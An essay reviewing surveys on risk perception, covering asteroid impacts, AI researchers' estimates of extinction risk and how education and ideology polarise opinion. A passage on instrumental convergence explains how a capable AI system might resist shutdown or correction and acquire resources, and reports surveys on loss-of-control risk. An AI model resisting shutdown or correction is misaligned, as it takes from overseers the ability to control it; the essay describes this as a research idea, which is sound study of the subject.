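Members of the public seem to have taken asteroids more seriously than the columnists did. Shortly after *Newsweek* put the danger on its cover in November 1992, Slovic and Peterson surveyed 200 students at the University of Oregon. Only about a quarter had heard of the hazard before. After reading seven pages of press articles about it, the students rated 24 hazards and placed asteroid impacts 14th for risk to the American public, below earthquakes and hurricanes but above floods, air travel and bacteria in food. They generally believed the scientists, and showed modest support for a search but considerable opposition to weapons in space.

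An impact also received extreme ratings for being unknown, uncontrollable and catastrophic, which should have put it near the top of the list under the theory of dread and unfamiliarity. The students seem to have ranked it lower because it felt remote, with only 6% expecting a catastrophic impact in the next 50 years. Some also misunderstood the probability. After reading that a civilisation-threatening impact can be expected every 300,000 to 1,000,000 years, 38% agreed that no such asteroid would appear for thousands of years. In fact, an impact is as likely next year as in any other year, and an average of one every 300,000 years means a 1 in 6,000 chance of one in the next 50 years.

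Americans have since come to see watching for asteroids as one of NASA's most important jobs. In a Pew survey in 2018, 62% called it a top priority, almost the same as for monitoring the climate (63%) and far more than for sending astronauts to Mars (18%). In 2023 asteroid monitoring came first, with 60%. Yet in a survey cited by Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023) in *Popular Impact*, Americans judged an impact the second least likely of 100 dangers.

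The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman conducted that survey and had described its results earlier, in *Divergent Reactions to Risk* (2014). He found that the 3,000 respondents had a good idea of how many people each danger kills, with a correlation of 0.82 between perceived and actual deaths, but that these perceptions explained little about what they wanted the government to do. Their priorities depended more on which victims they thought deserved protection and on whether they saw the problem as the government's business. An asteroid's victims would have done nothing to cause the danger, and no private citizen could stop it, which may be why so many people want NASA to watch for an impact they don't expect to happen.

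Melamed and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on education. In February 2023 they asked 2,971 people in the United States and Britain how likely an asteroid impact was in their lifetime. More than half chose an answer higher than "less than 1%", the lowest option and the one the researchers considered most accurate. In a regression adjusting for age, sex and income, the odds of a higher answer fell by about 12% with each additional level of education and rose by about 14% with each step of greater distrust in scientists. One passage of the paper reverses the relation with trust, but the regression and the team's conference slides both show that people who trusted scientists gave lower estimates.

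Both effects are small compared with that of being male, which lowered the odds by about 64%. The most accurate answer also depends on what people count as an impact. Chapman estimates that an object more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 100,000 years, so the chance of seeing one in a lifetime is well under 1%. But in 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring more than 1,500 people. A respondent who had that event in mind could sensibly have given a much higher figure.

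Education had no measurable relation with support for spending on asteroid defence, although people who thought an impact more likely supported it more. It seems that graduates can consider a disaster very unlikely and still want the government to guard against it. Learning about the subject also seems to make people take it more seriously. When asked to divide up an imaginary disaster budget, respondents gave planetary defence about 10.5% on average, and about three percentage points more at the end of the survey than at the start.

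All of these people were judging the danger from asteroids in general. In early 2025, people had a particular asteroid to judge, 2024 YR4, which was about 60 metres wide and could have destroyed a city. Borzych (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* that the estimated chance of it hitting the Earth in 2032 passed 1% in late January and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, the highest for any asteroid of comparable concern in at least 20 years. Two days later it was back below 1%, and further observations soon reduced it almost to zero. Astronomers thought the asteroid might hit the Moon instead, until de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) ruled that out in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*.

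The estimate behaved as it often does when an asteroid is going to miss, though to anyone following the news it could easily have looked like another false alarm by scientists who kept changing their minds. At first astronomers know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere within a very wide zone. Suppose the zone is a million kilometres long and the asteroid is equally likely to pass anywhere along it. The Earth, nearly 13,000 kilometres across, takes up about 1.3% of that length. If new observations shrink the zone to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside, the chance of a hit rises to about 3.2%. If further observations shrink the zone again and leave the Earth outside, the chance falls to zero. In an article for The Conversation, a planetary defence researcher argued that a bare probability gave the public little guidance in this case, and suggested waiting for more data or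 finding better ways to express the danger.

There is little research on whether graduates followed the changing figures more calmly than other people, or whether the outcome made either group more inclined to laugh at the next warning. Wier and McAleavy (2026), in *Preparedness Stakeholder Perception of Near-Earth Object Risk*, cite the asteroid as one reason for a new study comparing how the public, emergency managers and asteroid specialists see the danger. The first interviews are due in spring 2027.

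## What AI researchers believe, and what familiarity explains

Astronomers can use craters to estimate how often asteroids hit, but AI researchers have no similar record of past catastrophes, so surveys of their views on catastrophe collect judgements rather than measurements. Two of the largest surveys seem to contradict each other. In one, the typical researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. In the other, only about 3% of researchers named extinction as their greatest worry.

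### A median of 5% and a mean of 16%

The 5% comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group. In October 2023 it invited everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people took part. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that 1,321 participants estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

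The mean is higher than the median because the answers are lopsided. Since nobody can answer less than 0%, an answer can be at most five points below the median, but it can be up to 95 points above it. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median is 5%. The mean is 162 divided by 10, or 16.2%, and the two highest answers account for 120 of the 162 points. If the highest answer rose from 80% to 100%, the mean would rise by two points and the median would stay the same.

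The median better describes a typical researcher's view. An outsider who gave every researcher's estimate equal weight, including the extreme ones, would arrive at the mean. Neither measures how much researchers disagree.

AI Impacts randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of the extinction question. It also asked everyone to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, and to say how likely various long-run results were.

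| What participants judged | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run result is extremely bad, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Researchers gave higher answers to the question about control than to the general one, even though losing control is only one way AI could end humanity (a war fought with AI weapons is another). Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap between the means is probably too large to be chance, and the 2022 survey had shown the same pattern. Like YouGov's respondents on nuclear weapons, AI researchers seem to have found a disaster more likely when the question named a cause.

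The wording also combines extinction with disempowerment. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of the probability refers to literal extinction. Some participants wrote in other dangers, and she has the impression that AI researchers often worry more about those.

The figures are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". The answers may not have changed much, since the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. That stability is a little surprising, because between the last two surveys researchers brought forward their forecast for machines outperforming humans at every task by 13 years. An earlier date need not mean greater danger, but it leaves less time for safety research. Many people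 may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but not negligible".

### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers in 92 countries who had published AI papers. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked them to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, rather than to give probabilities. The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), jobs (7.1%) and hype about AI (5.1%) were all more common.

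The 3.4% depends partly on how the team categorized the answers. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, and that total includes some answers that had nothing to do with extinction. Even then, about nine in ten researchers named something else.

Researchers' answers varied with what they expected of AI. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Around 5% of those who thought it inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. For hype, the figures were 2% and 10%. A researcher who doubts that very capable AI will ever exist has little reason to fear losing control of it, so some of the disagreement about danger is a disagreement about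 how capable AI will become.

O'Donovan and colleagues published their paper in 2026, but their survey data are from mid-2024. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Some respondents who thought AGI impossible may have since changed their minds.

### The dispute over the questions

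Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read AI Impacts' questions in 2023 and declined to answer them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he thought many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. In his view, some required participants to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He said almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that participants were analyzing risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI was supposed to cause extinction.

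O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Part of its money came from Open Philanthropy, which promotes effective altruism, a movement very concerned about dangers from AI.

Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, even if other surveys ask about other things. She explains in the *FAQ* that this matters because people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. If that were true, it would be a good reason for the public to relax, but even rough guesses from researchers are enough to show that it is false.

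Dietterich is right that one of the four questions told participants to assume that such machines would exist, but this can't explain the result. The other three asked directly about extinction without that assumption, yet their medians were the same or higher and their means were all higher. Participants may have carried the assumption over from the earlier question, although those who thought it false could still answer 0%.

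His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI nearly a million times lower under one format than another. In the low-figure format, people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That seems right for people who already have a tiny number in mind, but it is less convincing for those who have none and choose one that sounds modest.

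Grace criticises the UCL survey too. AI Impacts paid participants $50 each and got answers from 15% of the people it contacted, while UCL paid nothing and, by her count, got answers from 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or about 4%.

A low response rate matters most if worried people are more likely to take part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing its survey's topic only as the future of AI progress. Of those who answered any questions, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The best evidence against such a bias comes from respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about extinction, and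 their median estimate was also 5%.

The two surveys contradict each other much less than the headlines suggest. AI Impacts also asked 1,345 participants how much concern 11 possible problems deserved. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by an AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh. UCL's participants gave much the same ranking. Like the American voters who expected extinction but cared more about other issues, a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist.

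The AI Impacts questions are a fairer test of whether AI researchers dismiss the danger, because the UCL question asks only for a person's greatest worry and so misses any lesser ones. The UCL question is still the fairer guide to what researchers spend their time worrying about. O'Donovan and colleagues go further and infer that researchers see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. That is doubtful, because they also found that half of researchers consider AGI inevitable.

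### Hope and fear in the same people

AI experts are far more hopeful than the public. For the Pew Research Center, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared 1,013 experts with 5,410 US adults surveyed in August 2024. McClain and colleagues found these differences:

| View | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
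| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |

The public was particularly pessimistic about AI's effect on work, according to the Benton Institute's summary of the report. Despite the experts' enthusiasm for AI, similar shares of both groups wanted more control and regulation of it, and both were sceptical about its role in news and elections.

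In Britain, as with the German academics, experts and the public disagreed more about what AI is good for than about what could go wrong. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their researchers' answers with a 2023 government survey of the UK public. They found that 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives at all, compared with 36% of the public. When choosing from a list of possible harms, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

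Many AI researchers who are optimistic about AI do not dismiss the risk of catastrophe. In AI Impacts' survey, 68% of participants thought that good long-run results from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad result such as extinction. They make up about a third of all participants (48% of 68%). Someone who sees a 60% chance of a wonderful future and a 10% chance of extinction counts as an optimist by this measure but is more worried than the median researcher.

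O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which Bao, Calice and Brossard found the same combination. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Holding both views is reasonable if both rest on the belief that AI will be very powerful. UCL's researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, even though they also worried more about existential risk and alignment.

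### Familiarity with the arguments

AI researchers might disagree about catastrophic risk because some have studied the arguments for it and others haven't. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. He invited 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading conference. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. So at least a fifth agreed with both statements, which is consistent if they think the danger is real but exaggerated.

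Field asked how well people knew several ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue some of the same intermediate goals whatever their final goals are. Suppose one AI system has to design a bridge and another has to make a company profitable. Neither can succeed if someone switches it off, and both would do better with more computing power and money. A sufficiently capable system might therefore resist shutdown even if nobody built in a desire to survive. The idea supports the third step of the alignment argument, in which a system with the wrong aims resists correction.

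Only 21% of the experts Field surveyed knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. His abstract says 21% had heard of it, but his results show that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among experts who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of the others.

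These results fit the idea that familiarity makes researchers more concerned, but the relation is weak. With a correlation of −0.23, familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Many respondents also seem to have accepted something very like the idea without recognising its name, since 51% in the same survey agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI systems.

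Familiarity seems to explain only part of the concern about AI in AI Impacts' data. Participants who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 9% for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Most of the less familiar group still didn't dismiss the danger. Grace and colleagues warn that the difference could arise because worried people choose to think about the subject more.

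### Careers and the people who choose them

Researchers whose salaries depend on AI have a motive to believe that it is safe, while safety researchers have the opposite motive because their funding depends on the danger being real. Sjöberg found that specialists give low ratings to risks they manage themselves, which suggests that such motives can matter.

If commercial interest strongly influenced researchers' views, those in companies should be less worried than those in universities, but the evidence is mixed. Both groups gave a median of 5% in AI Impacts' survey. Karanam, who sorted the UCL survey's answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a similarly small share of each group named existential risk. But company researchers in that survey were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. Field's industry respondents,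 of whom there were only about 18, also agreed slightly more than his academic respondents that catastrophic risks are overstated. Academics are an imperfect comparison, since their grants and reputations depend on AI too. Superforecasters have less at stake, and in a 2022 tournament they put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts. But they also knew less about the technology, so their answers don't settle the matter either.

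Self-selection can produce the same differences even if people's jobs don't affect their judgement. People who fear AI may go into safety research or avoid the field, leaving those who aren't worried to build the systems. In Field's survey, agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.6 among safety researchers and 3.3 among academics, on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same fellowship programme, which also funded the study.

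A small group like this can create a correlation between familiarity and concern even if familiarity has no effect on anyone else. For example, 100 experts might include ten safety researchers who all know what instrumental convergence is and all reject the claim that the risks are overstated. Ten of the other 90 might also know the term, and the risks might seem overstated to exactly half of those who know it and exactly half of those who don't.

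| Imagined experts | Number | Think risks overstated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the term | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Do not know it | 80 | 40 | 50% |

People who know the term look far more concerned, and the correlation is −0.20, close to Field's −0.23. The example doesn't prove that his result arose this way. Recalculating his correlation without the safety researchers would test this. If it stayed near −0.23, their presence could not be the explanation.

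### Narrow specialisation

AI is a collection of specialities, and experts in one may know little about the others. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares an AI researcher with no background in safety to a software developer who knows little about cybersecurity. A specialist in image recognition may never have had to consider what a far more capable system would do if someone tried to turn it off.

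Field's figures suggest that the gaps in researchers' knowledge extend beyond safety. While 63% of his experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, 43% said the same of empirical risk minimisation, a basic principle in the theory of machine learning. Safety researchers were slightly less familiar than the others with the technical concepts on his list. A sceptic could therefore reverse the familiarity explanation and argue that people worry about AI because they know less about how it works.

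Specialists may also differ in what they count as evidence. Field cites a distinction by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt between an engineering approach, which starts from the faults of existing systems, and a philosophical one, which asks how extremely advanced systems would behave. Someone who takes the engineering approach can understand instrumental convergence and still give it little weight because nobody has tested it on the systems it describes. More reading would do little to change that person's view, but experiments on real systems might change it considerably.

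### Why correlation cannot choose between them

Explanations based on familiarity, career and specialisation all predict that people who know the AI safety literature will be more concerned about AI risk. Reading it may have worried them, or they may have read it because they were already worried. A safety job could have given them both the knowledge and a reason to keep believing in the danger. Specialists in other fields may not have had time to read the literature and may be unconcerned for unrelated reasons. A survey that questions each person only once will find the same correlation in every case.

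An experiment can separate these possibilities because participants don't choose what they read, so those who read about the alignment problem can't have done so because they were already worried. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts: an account of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, two other warnings about technology, and a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects.

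This result counts against the idea that researchers would change their minds as soon as they read the arguments. It is weak evidence against a slower effect, because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, and a few minutes' reading covers little of a large literature. A better test would be to survey doctoral students before they choose a speciality and again some years later. If students who began with the same opinions came to differ according to what they had read, even within the same kind of job, familiarity would be the likelier cause.

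## How ideology and education combine

On politically divisive subjects, knowledge can go with more concern in one political group and less in another, although researchers who study AI experts' beliefs usually expect a single relation. More educated American liberals tend to worry more about climate change than other liberals do, while more educated conservatives tend to worry less than other conservatives. The gap between liberals and conservatives is therefore widest among the best educated. If AI became partisan in the same way, graduates could hold the most extreme views on both sides, and a poll comparing all graduates with everyone else might show no difference.

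### A regression that lets education work both ways

A simple regression gives education a single coefficient, which assumes that a degree affects everyone alike. Researchers who doubt this add an interaction term, the product of education and ideology:

*concern = a + b₁ × degree + b₂ × conservative + b₃ × (degree × conservative) + error*

"Conservative" is coded like "degree", with 1 for a conservative and 0 for a liberal. The product is always zero for a liberal, so a degree changes a liberal's concern by *b₁*. It changes a conservative's concern by *b₁ + b₃*.

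Suppose that people rate their concern from 0 to 10, and that *a* = 6, *b₁* = 1, *b₂* = −1 and *b₃* = −2. A conservative graduate then scores 6 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 4.

| | No degree | Degree | Effect of a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Conservatives | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Gap | 1 | 3 | |

A degree raises concern on the left and lowers it on the right, so the gap between left and right is two points wider among graduates, which is the size of *b₃*. If both ideologies are equally common at each level of education, graduates and non-graduates both average 5.5, and a pollster who ignored ideology would conclude that education made no difference.

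### Climate change and nuclear power

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 US adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. People with more science knowledge or greater numeracy (skill at reasoning with numbers) rated the risk very slightly lower, with correlations of −0.05 for science knowledge and −0.09 for numeracy. The researchers were testing whether people underrate the danger because they don't understand the science, in which case both correlations should have been positive.

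Values mattered far more. Hierarchical individualists, who accept social ranks and dislike government interference, gave climate change an average rating of 3.15. Egalitarian communitarians, who prefer equality and collective responsibility, gave it 7.4. These outlooks overlap with party but are not the same, since the average member of each group was an independent who leaned towards a party. Higher scores on science and numeracy went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap between the groups' views on nuclear power also widened as scores rose.

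The gap widens modestly as test scores rise. If ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about three points, going from one standard deviation below the average test score to one above it would raise concern by about half a point among egalitarian communitarians and lower it by about 0.7 points among hierarchical individualists. The gap would grow by 1.2 points, but the average gap was already more than four points, and people who knew little science also disagreed sharply.

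Kahan and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that one person's opinion of climate change has no effect on the climate but can affect that person's friendships and work. They imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who admits to being anxious about the climate, and an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Both risk being shunned, so each is better off agreeing with colleagues, and a person who reasons well should be better at finding grounds to do so. The researchers described this explanation as provisional and said it needed experiments. The same incentive could apply to AI, since no ordinary voter's opinion of extinction risk will prevent or cause a disaster.

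### Subjects that polarise with education and subjects that don't

Some scientific controversies do not follow this pattern. In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) examined six topics using combined 2006 and 2010 data from the General Social Survey, a large national survey of Americans. They measured education in three ways: highest qualification, whether a person had taken science courses at school and college, and score on a science quiz. For each topic and measure, they ran a regression with an interaction term like *b₃*, adjusting for age, sex and race.

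| Subject | Qualifications | Science courses | Science quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | Wider gap | Wider gap | Wider gap |
| Human evolution | Wider gap | Wider gap | Wider gap |
| Big Bang | Wider gap | Wider gap | No clear change |
| Climate change | No clear change | Wider gap | Wider gap |
| Nanotechnology | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Genetically modified food | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

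"Wider gap" means that liberals and conservatives with more education differed more, by an amount unlikely to be due to chance. Small coefficients compound across the scales. On evolution, each extra level of education combined with each extra step of conservatism multiplied the odds of accepting the science by 0.92. Education had five levels and conservatism seven, so the model applies this factor 24 times (four steps times six) across the full range of both scales. The odds ratio between the most liberal and the most conservative respondents is therefore about seven times as large among people with a graduate degree as among those who did not finish high school.

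The evidence on climate change is the weakest, because the regression included only 141 people. They also had to assume that climate change was happening and say how much it would concern them, which is awkward for someone who thinks it isn't. But Drummond and Fischhoff cite several earlier studies that found the same pattern on climate change.

Nanotechnology and genetically modified food are the most useful comparisons for AI. Both were new technologies that had caused public argument, but neither had become a left-right political issue. Education did not polarise people over either of them, so a subject can be controversial and hard to understand without polarising graduates. People who trusted scientists more were more likely to accept the science on all six subjects, but this trust had no clear effect on how far education or ideology divided people.

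### The motivated numeracy experiment

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion that suits one's identity or interests. If skilled reasoners do more of it, that would explain why education widens political gaps. Kahan et al. (2017) tested this by giving 1,111 US adults a table of invented results that is easy to misread.

*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a version of the problem. Crime increased in 223 cities with gun control and decreased in 75. It increased in 107 cities without gun control and decreased in 21. The cities with gun control did better, because crime rose in 75% of them (223 of 298) and in 84% of the others (107 of 128). But many people see that 223 is much larger than 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime.

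Kahan et al. gave some participants a table about a ban on carrying concealed handguns and others a table about a skin cream. They swapped the column headings at random, so the correct answer favoured the ban or cream for some participants and counted against it for others. Most participants (59%) got the answer wrong. Numerate people did better on the skin cream table whatever their politics, but on the handgun table numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited their political side.

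| Participants | Correct answer | Advantage of high numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | Ban reduced crime | 32 points |
| Liberal Democrats | Ban increased crime | 11 points |
| Conservative Republicans | Ban increased crime | 21 points |
| Conservative Republicans | Ban reduced crime | 3 points |

Kahan et al. concluded that numerate people do the harder calculation only when a careless reading of the data gives an unwelcome answer. As a result, people whose politics fitted the correct answer outperformed those whose politics did not by 25 percentage points at low numeracy and 45 at high numeracy. The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

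Later experiments have mostly failed to find the effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful independent replication, in Australia, against six failures and three mixed results. Kahan and Ellen Peters had argued that small and unrepresentative samples might explain failures. A guest post for Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), also questioned whether one of the failed studies was a convincing replication.

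Stagnaro and colleagues designed their own test to address the objection about samples. They used a national panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was representative enough, and recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as the original study. Each person saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were nine percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy just as much when the answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome. On gun control, more numerate people even showed less political bias than less numerate people (two points compared with 19), although this difference could be due to chance.

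*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* reports broadly similar findings. Participants favoured whichever of two fictitious studies fitted their attitude to climate change, and numerate people were better at telling the two apart. It was unclear whether numeracy changed the political direction of the bias.

There is good evidence that people read political data with some bias, but the evidence that skilled people are more biased is now weak. The survey results of Kahan and colleagues and of Drummond and Fischhoff still need explaining, because they don't depend on this experiment.

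### Knowing what one's side believes

Educated people may differ from others mainly in how well they know their side's position. They learn it from elite cues, which are signals from party leaders, experts or commentators about what their side believes. Two conservatives might be equally willing to follow their party on climate change, but only the one who reads political news will know what the party's leaders say. Education would then widen the gap between the two sides because educated people tend to follow the news more, even if education had no effect on how they weigh evidence.

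Drummond and Fischhoff speculate that educated people are more likely to know which side their group has taken, and their results fit this well. Education widened the gap between groups on the four subjects with well-known sides, but not on the two without them. Some religious groups had taken positions on nanotechnology, but had not publicised them enough for most people to know, however well educated. Drummond and Fischhoff also consider overconfidence as an explanation. Earlier studies found the same widening gap among people who merely thought they knew a lot about a subject, which is hard to explain by superior reasoning.

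Following a cue can be reasonable, since few people can check a climate model and a person may sincerely think their own party's experts are more honest. Under Kahan's explanation, by contrast, people resist evidence they could otherwise have understood.

Experiments could separate the two explanations. Researchers might choose a hazard on which no party had spoken, give everyone the same evidence about it, and tell a random half of the participants what each party's leaders thought. If educated people polarise only because they know the party cues better, participants in this half should polarise equally, whatever their education. If educated people are better at interpreting evidence to suit their party, the more educated participants in this half should still polarise more. Surveys that measure numeracy separately from political knowledge could also help. If the cue explanation is right,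 political knowledge should widen the partisan gap, and numeracy should add little once political knowledge is held constant.

Outside an experiment, it is harder to tell whether politicians shape their voters' views or follow them. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) compared attitudes in Germany and the United States to moderating AI systems, for example to make them safer or less biased. Supporters of the German Greens and the US Democrats favoured moderation more than supporters of other parties did, which matches what politicians in those parties say. This match could reflect influence in either direction, because politicians also adopt positions that their voters already hold.

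### White men who see little risk

Some well-educated people rate almost every kind of hazard as low risk. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported a survey of about 1,500 Americans in which white men saw less risk than white women or non-white people of either sex did. The difference came mostly from about 30% of the white men, who gave extremely low ratings. These men had more education and higher incomes than the other respondents, were more conservative, and trusted institutions and authorities more.

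Knowledge of science is unlikely to explain why women rate the risks of nuclear power higher than men do. Richard Barke and others found in 1997 that this difference also held among scientists.

Status is one explanation. Well-off white men have more control over technology, profit more from it and can more easily avoid its harms, so the world may look safer to them. A survey that Anna Olofsson and Saman Rashid published in 2011 supports this. Men and women in Sweden, where the sexes are relatively equal, rated risks about the same, while people with a foreign background rated them higher.

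In 2007, Kahan and others proposed an explanation based on identity. In their survey of about 1,800 Americans, the low ratings came mainly from white men with hierarchical and individualist values. They argued that these men owe their standing to activities such as commerce and industry, and so resist claims that those activities are harmful. Identity explains better than status why most white men, who share many of the same advantages, do not give unusually low ratings, but status explains better why the difference between men and women can vary from country to country. Both may contribute, since people with high status have more to defend.

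If such men are common among engineers and executives, they add to the problem of social background that Rowe and Wright found in comparisons of experts with the public. It is unclear whether a minority of very unworried men also accounts for the gap between women and men in concern about AI.

### COVID-19: a partisan gap within weeks

COVID-19 became a partisan subject in the United States within a few weeks, whereas climate change took decades. Shana Gadarian, Sara Wallace Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans in late March 2020, soon after the first lockdowns. Republicans were already less worried than Democrats and less likely to report washing their hands more or avoiding contact with others. By July, according to the Pew Research Center, 85% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans considered the virus a major threat to public health.

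Jon Green and colleagues analysed tweets by members of Congress and found that, from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Democrats discussed it more often and stressed the danger to health, while Republicans emphasised China and businesses more. This fits the idea that voters followed their leaders. However, the first large outbreaks were in cities such as New York, where many Democrats live, so some of the early gap between the parties' voters may have come from direct experience.

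Biased reading of data seems to have contributed little to partisan disagreement about COVID-19. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people tables like those in the numeracy experiment, on subjects including masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans were about equally accurate in every version, even though their parties disagreed about these subjects. People can apparently agree on what a table shows and still disagree about the disease, perhaps because they seldom see such tables and get most of their information from sources they trust.

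For other novel catastrophic risks, the pandemic shows that a lack of partisan division at the start is no guarantee that it will last.

### AI becomes more partisan

Opinion on AI did not at first divide clearly along political lines. A survey that Zhang and Dafoe published in 2019 found that Democrats were somewhat more supportive of developing AI, but found no significant relation between party and how important people thought it was to govern AI. In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally afraid that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that liberals have since become much more concerned, while conservatives' level of concern has barely changed.

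| Poll and question | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023: concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| YouGov, 2026: same question | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
| Pew, 2023: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% of Democrats | 59% of Republicans |
| Pew, June 2025: same question | 51% of Democrats | 50% of Republicans |
| YouGov, March 2026: concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans |
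| YouGov, September 2026: AI's risks are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |

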